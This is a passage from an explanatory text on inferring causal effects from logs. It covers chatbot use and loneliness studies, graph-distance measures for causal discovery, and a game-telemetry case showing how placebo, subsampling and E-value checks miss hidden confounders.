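Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways of using the log to recommend one of 20 models for summarizing news, with a language model scoring the summaries. They measured how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 experimental ratings and 2,000 log records, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. But they created both the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling the same stored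 summaries. A method that used only the confounded log came second of six overall, which suggests that the artificial confounding did little harm in these tests, though a real log could be much more misleading.

### Loneliness in logs and in trials

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied the relation between chatbots and loneliness both by observing users and by running a randomized experiment. They ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotions. They also compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among voice mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

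Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues than other users'. In a survey with 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey covered only website users who chose to answer. The comparison also can't show whether heavy use changed people or people with certain needs became heavy users. Following power users over time can mislead too, because people who enter a study on an unusually heavy day will tend to use the service less afterwards, even if nothing about them has changed.

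The same project ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 participants. Phang and colleagues report that very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence in both the platform data and the trial. The trial randomised the version of ChatGPT and the instructions for using it, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The finding about heavy use is therefore observational in both studies, and the same confounder could have produced it in both. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial could compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but not with using no chatbot.

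People using voice also had better well-being when the analysis controlled for how long they used it. The assigned version can affect how long people use it, so this comparison can also mislead. Suppose that, whichever version they get, the half of participants who start out lonely score 6 on a loneliness scale at the end and the rest score 2. With voice, all the lonely participants and 60 percent of the others talk for a long time. With text, 80 percent of the lonely participants and 20 percent of the others do.

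| Average loneliness | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Short use | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Voice looks better both among people who use the assistant for a long time and among those who use it for a short time, although it has no effect. This shows that random assignment alone isn't enough to support the trial's result, though the result could still be right.

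Observing people for longer doesn't settle the direction of causation either. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the results suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using chatbots may then make them lonelier. If loneliness does lead people to chatbots, a simple comparison of users with non-users will overstate how much chatbots increase loneliness. A bereavement or a move to a new city could also lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

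*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial that randomly assigned adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, or to carry on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). People in the chatbot group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed feelings and ate dinner alone more often. They also rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that judged its assistant by users' ratings could have counted those conversations as a success.

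In Fresh and Shin's terms, this is the effect of assignment to daily personal conversations. It is not the effect of any particular assistant or reply, because participants chose their own tools and the researchers never saw what anyone wrote. Participants also knew their group, which may have affected how they described their feelings. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial's plan, raises the possibility that discussing personal matters every day encourages people to dwell on their problems. A paper diary might do the same, but the French control group did not keep one.

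A smaller Canadian trial that did include a diary assigned 296 first-term university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a diary. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the diary.

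Earlier experiments found a benefit over shorter periods. Knowledge at Wharton describes studies in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The benefit was small when the bot was told to be helpful but not empathetic, and absent when it was told to be useless. In another study, people who talked to the empathetic bot daily for a week also reported feeling less lonely. These results and the French ones could both be right, since a conversation can cheer someone up for the evening while a month of such evenings leaves less time for friends. The interventions also differed, because the Wharton studies changed how the bot behaved, while the French trial changed how people used whatever assistant they liked.

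In both the observational studies and the French trial, more chatbot use goes with more loneliness, but the estimates of how much of this association is influence may still differ. The French design could help measure that difference. Fréget and colleagues planned to estimate the relation between AI use and loneliness in the trial's own sample before assigning anyone, adjusting for age, gender, education, relationship status, household size and the number of friends a person had at fifteen. They expected the trial to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, so even a small effect of chatbots could be statistically significant. If assignment is a valid instrument for AI use, using it as one would put the trial's estimate on the same scale as the observational one. Any gap between them could then reflect lonely people turning to chatbots, or a difference between the conversations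 people seek out and the ones they have because a researcher asked them to.

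## Testing whether a learned graph gives the right effect

Experiments can show how wrong an estimate from a log is, as they did for links and adverts on Facebook. Analysts who learn a causal graph from a log usually have no experiment to compare it with. Researchers often judge discovery methods by how closely their graphs match the true graph in simulations, but a nearly correct graph can still give the wrong effect.

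### Counting wrong arrows

The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. The counts of wrong arrows for NOTEARS and its rivals were structural Hamming distances.

Two graphs with the same number of errors can give different effect estimates, as the football example shows. In the true graph, being a fan affects both seeing the clip and searching, and the clip has no effect on searching. Suppose two algorithms each get one arrow wrong. The first adds a false arrow from the clip to searching, and the second reverses the arrow between fandom and the clip. An analyst using the first algorithm's graph still adjusts for fandom and correctly estimates an effect of zero. In the second algorithm's graph, the clip turns people into fans, so the analyst adjusts for nothing and reports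 the raw gap of 30 percentage points.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, give an example with five variables, and so 20 possible effects of one variable on another. Adding one false arrow leaves all 20 correct, while reversing one arrow can make 8 of them wrong. Very different graphs can also give the same effects. If a graph without loops contains every true arrow, extra arrows only make the analyst adjust for more variables than necessary, which does no harm when data are unlimited. For example, if ten variables have no effect on one another, a graph with an arrow between every pair has 45 false arrows, yet every effect calculated from it is correct.

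For this reason, Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, count the effects an analyst would get wrong by using the learned graph. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, extend the idea to graphs with latent confounders. They point out that even when the true graph is unknown, such a measure can show whether the differences between two candidate graphs change the effect of interest.

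Which method does better also depends on the graphs used to test them. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared a score-based method called FLOP with a version of LiNGAM on simulated data with 50 variables. FLOP made fewer errors on randomly generated graphs but more on simple chains, where its score can't determine which way the arrows point. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of graph produced a log can't tell which result applies to it.

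### A game with an optional fighting mode

In *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026) used a real log to evaluate graphs by the effect they imply. The suspected cause is the player-versus-player mode of an online role-playing game, an optional arena where people fight each other instead of computer-controlled opponents. Although the arena isn't an AI system, it has the same self-selection problem as a recommender, because keen players may be more likely both to try it and to return the next day whatever happens there.

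The full log covers 77,698 users over five months. Dang and colleagues studied the 1,280 paying players who had complete records and were still active when they became eligible for the arena. Of these, 263 tried the arena in their first 24 hours. Among those 263, 89 percent returned the next day, compared with 65 percent of the rest.

The two groups already differed before anyone entered the arena. Among players who later tried it, 73 percent had connected a cryptocurrency wallet to the game, compared with 42 percent of the others. On average, they had also fought 18.9 battles against the computer, compared with 8.7, and played 5.3 sessions, compared with 3.5. The only other variable in the analysis, the time each player had spent on the first level, was similar in both groups.

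Dang and colleagues used three algorithms that assume causal sufficiency: PC and two score-based searches, GRaSP and BOSS. They ran each algorithm at seven settings, for 21 runs per set of constraints on the graph. They kept a graph only if it had no arrows of undecided direction, implied a set of variables to adjust for, and left enough overlap between players who tried the arena and players who didn't. They then estimated the effect with a method that models both who tries the arena and who returns.

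The constraints came from the order of events and from how the game records its data. Each row of this table adds one constraint to those above it.

| Constraint | Usable runs | Estimated effect on returning |
|---|---|---|
| Returning affects nothing else | 10 of 21 | 0.239 |
| Nothing affects wallet connection | 0 of 21 | None |
| Battles affect the number of sessions | 21 of 21 | 0.174 |
| The arena doesn't affect time on the first level | 21 of 21 | 0.174 |

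The estimate of 0.239 is just the raw gap of 24 percentage points, because in all ten usable graphs under the weakest constraint, nothing affects who tries the arena, so there is nothing to adjust for. These graphs passed because they gave a definite answer, although the differences between the groups make that answer hard to believe. Under the second constraint, every graph had at least one undecided arrow.

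### Three algorithms with one answer

Under the full set of constraints, all three algorithms gave 0.174 at every setting. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because the analysis made the same adjustment to the same data every time and so had to get the same number. The algorithms search for graphs in different ways and returned three different graphs, but in each one, wallet connection is the only variable with an arrow into trying the arena, so the analysis adjusted for wallet connection alone.

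Dang and colleagues themselves warn that different algorithms can share a bias. These three algorithms used the same data and constraints, relied on closely related statistical models, and assumed no latent confounders.

All three graphs also wrongly show that trying the arena affects how many battles and sessions a player has had. This is impossible, because the researchers counted only battles and sessions from before the player first tried it. An analyst should not adjust for consequences of trying the arena, so the software did not adjust for either variable. But since both came before the arena, they could be confounders.

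The next table gives the results when the analysis includes them. It covers 1,170 players because Dang and colleagues removed 110 who had no close counterparts in the other group.

| Adjusted for | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.194 | Not reported |
| Wallet | 0.139 | 0.081 to 0.198 |
| Wallet and battles | 0.075 | −0.009 to 0.158 |
| Wallet, battles and sessions | 0.043 | −0.047 to 0.133 |
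| All four variables | 0.056 | −0.033 to 0.144 |

Adjusting for all four variables seems more reasonable than adjusting for one, because all four precede the arena. The resulting interval includes both zero and the main estimate of 0.139, so we can't tell from these data whether the arena brings anyone back.

Dang and colleagues also tried forbidding the arena from affecting any of the four earlier variables. All 21 runs then implied adjusting for wallet connection, battles and sessions. But each graph left the arrow between battles and time on the first level undecided, so the rule against undecided arrows excluded them all, even though that arrow did not change what to adjust for. Without the restriction, the procedure had accepted graphs with impossible arrows.

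The intervals in the table also leave out uncertainty about the graph. In *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024) explain that ordinary intervals are invalid when an analyst uses the same data to choose a graph and to estimate an effect. They instead repeat the discovery many times with small random changes to the test results, then combine the intervals from the resulting graphs.

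*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) analyses a case much like this one, in which a variable such as earlier battles could be either a confounder or a step between cause and effect. If the variable is weakly connected to the suspected cause, mistaking one role for the other changes the estimate only slightly. When the connection is strong but the evidence about its direction is weak, two graphs fit almost equally well but imply clearly different effects, so the confidence interval has to be wide enough to include both.

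Zhao also shows that combining the intervals from all the candidate graphs is valid, though cautious, as long as one of the graphs is right. Combining the four intervals in the table gives a range from −0.047 to 0.198. An analyst who is unsure which variables to adjust for should therefore report that the arena could do anything from lowering the return rate by almost 5 percentage points to raising it by almost 20.

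### A second game

Dang and colleagues repeated the analysis on public records of World of Warcraft characters, replacing wallet connection with guild membership and trying the arena with visiting a player-versus-player zone. They looked for a first visit within a day, a week or two weeks, then checked whether each character appeared in the following 24 hours. Each version covered more than 9,300 characters.

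With one day, none of the runs produced an estimate under any of the four sets of constraints. With a week, 13 of 21 runs produced one under the full set, and with two weeks, 14 did. But in each case only 7 of the estimates were possible, because the others implied that visiting the zone changed the chance of returning by more than 100 percentage points.

The constraints that helped in the first game did not always help here. Without the requirement that battles affect the number of sessions, no run on the first game gave an estimate under the remaining constraints. In the two-week World of Warcraft data, dropping the same requirement increased the number of runs with an estimate from 14 to 17, and the number with a possible estimate from 7 to 14. An analyst therefore can't assume that constraints that worked on one log will work on another.

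Neither game had an experiment, so this replication can't show whether any estimate was right. It tests only how often the procedure gives a usable answer.

### Placebos, subsamples and hidden confounders

An analyst can try to refute an estimate obtained from a graph. Dang and colleagues used DoWhy, a software library that automates several such tests. *DoWhy* (Sharma and Kiciman, 2020) describes a placebo test, which replaces the suspected cause with a random variable and estimates the effect again. The new estimate should be close to zero. When Dang and colleagues randomly shuffled the record of who had tried the arena, the estimated effect was −0.004.

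This test can reveal a faulty estimation method but not confounding, because shuffling removes the confounding along with any real effect. In the football example, shuffling the record of who saw the clip makes fans equally common among those marked as having seen it and those marked as not. Both groups then have a search rate of 35 percent, so the placebo effect is zero, even though the unadjusted comparison in the real data is wrong by 30 percentage points. Dang and colleagues list remaining confounding among the problems a placebo test could reveal, which seems to overstate what this version can detect.

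A negative control is better suited to that purpose. It replaces the random variable with a real one that has no causal connection with the exposure or behaviour under study but, as *Negative controls and how to use them* explains, has the same hidden confounders. Football searches from the week before the clip would work, because the clip can't have affected them. If fans and others searched at their usual rates that week, the people who later saw the clip were already searching 30 points more often than those who didn't. The clip would appear to have affected searches made before it was shown, which would reveal the confounding.

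The game's log allows a similar check. If wallet connection accounts for all the confounding, then among players with the same wallet status, those who tried the arena should not have fought more battles beforehand than those who didn't. Adjusting for battles lowered the estimate from 0.139 to 0.075, which suggests that they had fought more, so the main analysis would probably have failed this check.

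Passing such a check isn't proof either. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, notes that two opposing biases can cancel and hide the confounding. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2024) adds that a test is informative only under extra assumptions, which can be strong.

Subsampling repeats the estimate on random parts of the data. Sharma and Kiciman classify it as a test of the estimation step only. Dang and colleagues drew 100 samples at each of four sizes. The average estimates were 0.176 with 10 percent of players, 0.106 with 50 percent, 0.133 with 80 percent and 0.131 with 90 percent. All are positive, but they vary enough to call for caution about the size of the effect. Subsampling can't detect confounding because a random half of players has the same mix of keen and casual players as the whole. In the football example, a large random sample would again give a false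 effect of about 30 points.

The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for an entire estimate. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start from the most that a confounder can inflate a risk ratio, the number of times as likely an outcome is with the exposure as without it. Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common among exposed people as among the rest, and makes the outcome b times as likely. It can inflate the risk ratio by at most

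B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.2, so a hidden confounder such as smoking would need a very strong association with both feeding and death to explain the difference by itself.

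For the arena, the risk ratio is 1.19 and the E-value is 1.66. Recorded variables have associations nearly this strong. Wallet connection was 1.74 times as common among players who tried the arena, and players with a wallet were about 1.5 times as likely to return. A hidden trait with the same associations could inflate a risk ratio by a factor of up to 1.17, so correcting for it could lower the arena's ratio from 1.19 to about 1.02.

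VanderWeele and Ding stress that an E-value depends on what the analysis has adjusted for. The 1.66 refers to confounding beyond wallet connection, some of which may be observed, since the log records earlier battles and sessions. They also recommend calculating an E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect. For the main estimate, this is 1.48. After adjustment for all four variables, it is 1, the lowest possible value, because the interval includes zero.

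### A simulation with a known effect

To find out how often these checks approve a wrong answer, Dang and colleagues simulated players for whom they knew the true effect. They generated 100 data sets of 1,280 players for each of four situations and ran the three algorithms at three settings on every data set, for 900 runs per situation. They counted an estimate as close if it was within 5 percentage points of the true effect. The table covers three of the situations.

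| Situation | True effect | Estimates close to the truth | Average error | Wrong among runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confounders recorded | 10.1 points | 85.4% | 1.8 points | 10.0% |
| Latent confounder | 10.2 points | 0% | 13.9 points | 100% |
| Recorded confounder that is hard to detect | 11.6 points | 1.3% | 11.1 points | 98.6% |

When the log recorded every confounder and the algorithms could find them, the procedure worked fairly well. With a latent confounder, 96.7 percent of runs passed the placebo, subsampling and E-value checks, but all of those runs gave the wrong effect. The average error was larger than the effect. The checks can therefore fail almost completely, but because Dang and colleagues built this confounder into the data, the result doesn't show how often they fail on real logs.

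The checks fail because none of them tests for the hidden variable. The placebo test removes the variable's influence, and subsampling leaves it in every subsample. The E-value can even make the result look more secure, because a stronger confounder can create a larger apparent effect, which has a higher E-value.

Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 players left the average error near 14 points, even though the share of runs that passed every check rose from 76 to 98 percent. The error persisted because more data made the estimate more precise but did not change the fact that it measured the wrong quantity.

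In the third situation, the log contained everything needed for a correct answer. But the confounder had a curved relationship with trying the arena and almost no linear one, so the algorithms easily missed the arrow between them, and the analysis did not adjust for the confounder. An analyst who adjusted for every variable recorded before exposure would have included it, although a purely linear adjustment might still have been inadequate.

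FCI allows for latent confounders but was little help in detecting them. It found signs of one near the suspected cause or the outcome in 53.3 percent of runs with a latent confounder, and in 48.3 percent of runs where every confounder was recorded. Dang and colleagues ran FCI and five related algorithms on the real game's log. Only five of the 42 runs gave an estimate. All five used the same algorithm, and their estimates ranged from 0 to 0.39. The close agreement on 0.174 therefore came only from algorithms that assume there are no latent confounders.

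In the simulation, graphs with more wrong arrows tended to give larger errors in the effect when all the situations were combined, but this relationship was much weaker within each situation. Of the half of graphs closest to the true graph, 51.1 percent still gave an effect that was wrong by more than 5 points.

The procedure was better at rejecting answers. In the fourth situation, where the arena had no effect on whether players returned, it excluded 877 of the 900 runs before estimating anything, and none of the other 23 passed all the later checks. It also gave no answer for the one-day World of Warcraft data, and the impossible estimates from the longer periods were easy to discard. Testing different adjustments on the first game also showed that the main estimate depended on leaving out earlier battles.

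If an estimate survives, an analyst can use the E-value to judge whether a specific confounder could explain it. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming possible confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured variables. In the game, one possible confounder is free time, which could lead someone both to try the arena and to log in the next day. If having a free weekend were 1.66 times as common among players who tried the arena, and made players 1.66 times as likely to return, it could account for the whole estimate. The log doesn't record free time, but a survey of a few hundred players could show whether differences that large are plausible.
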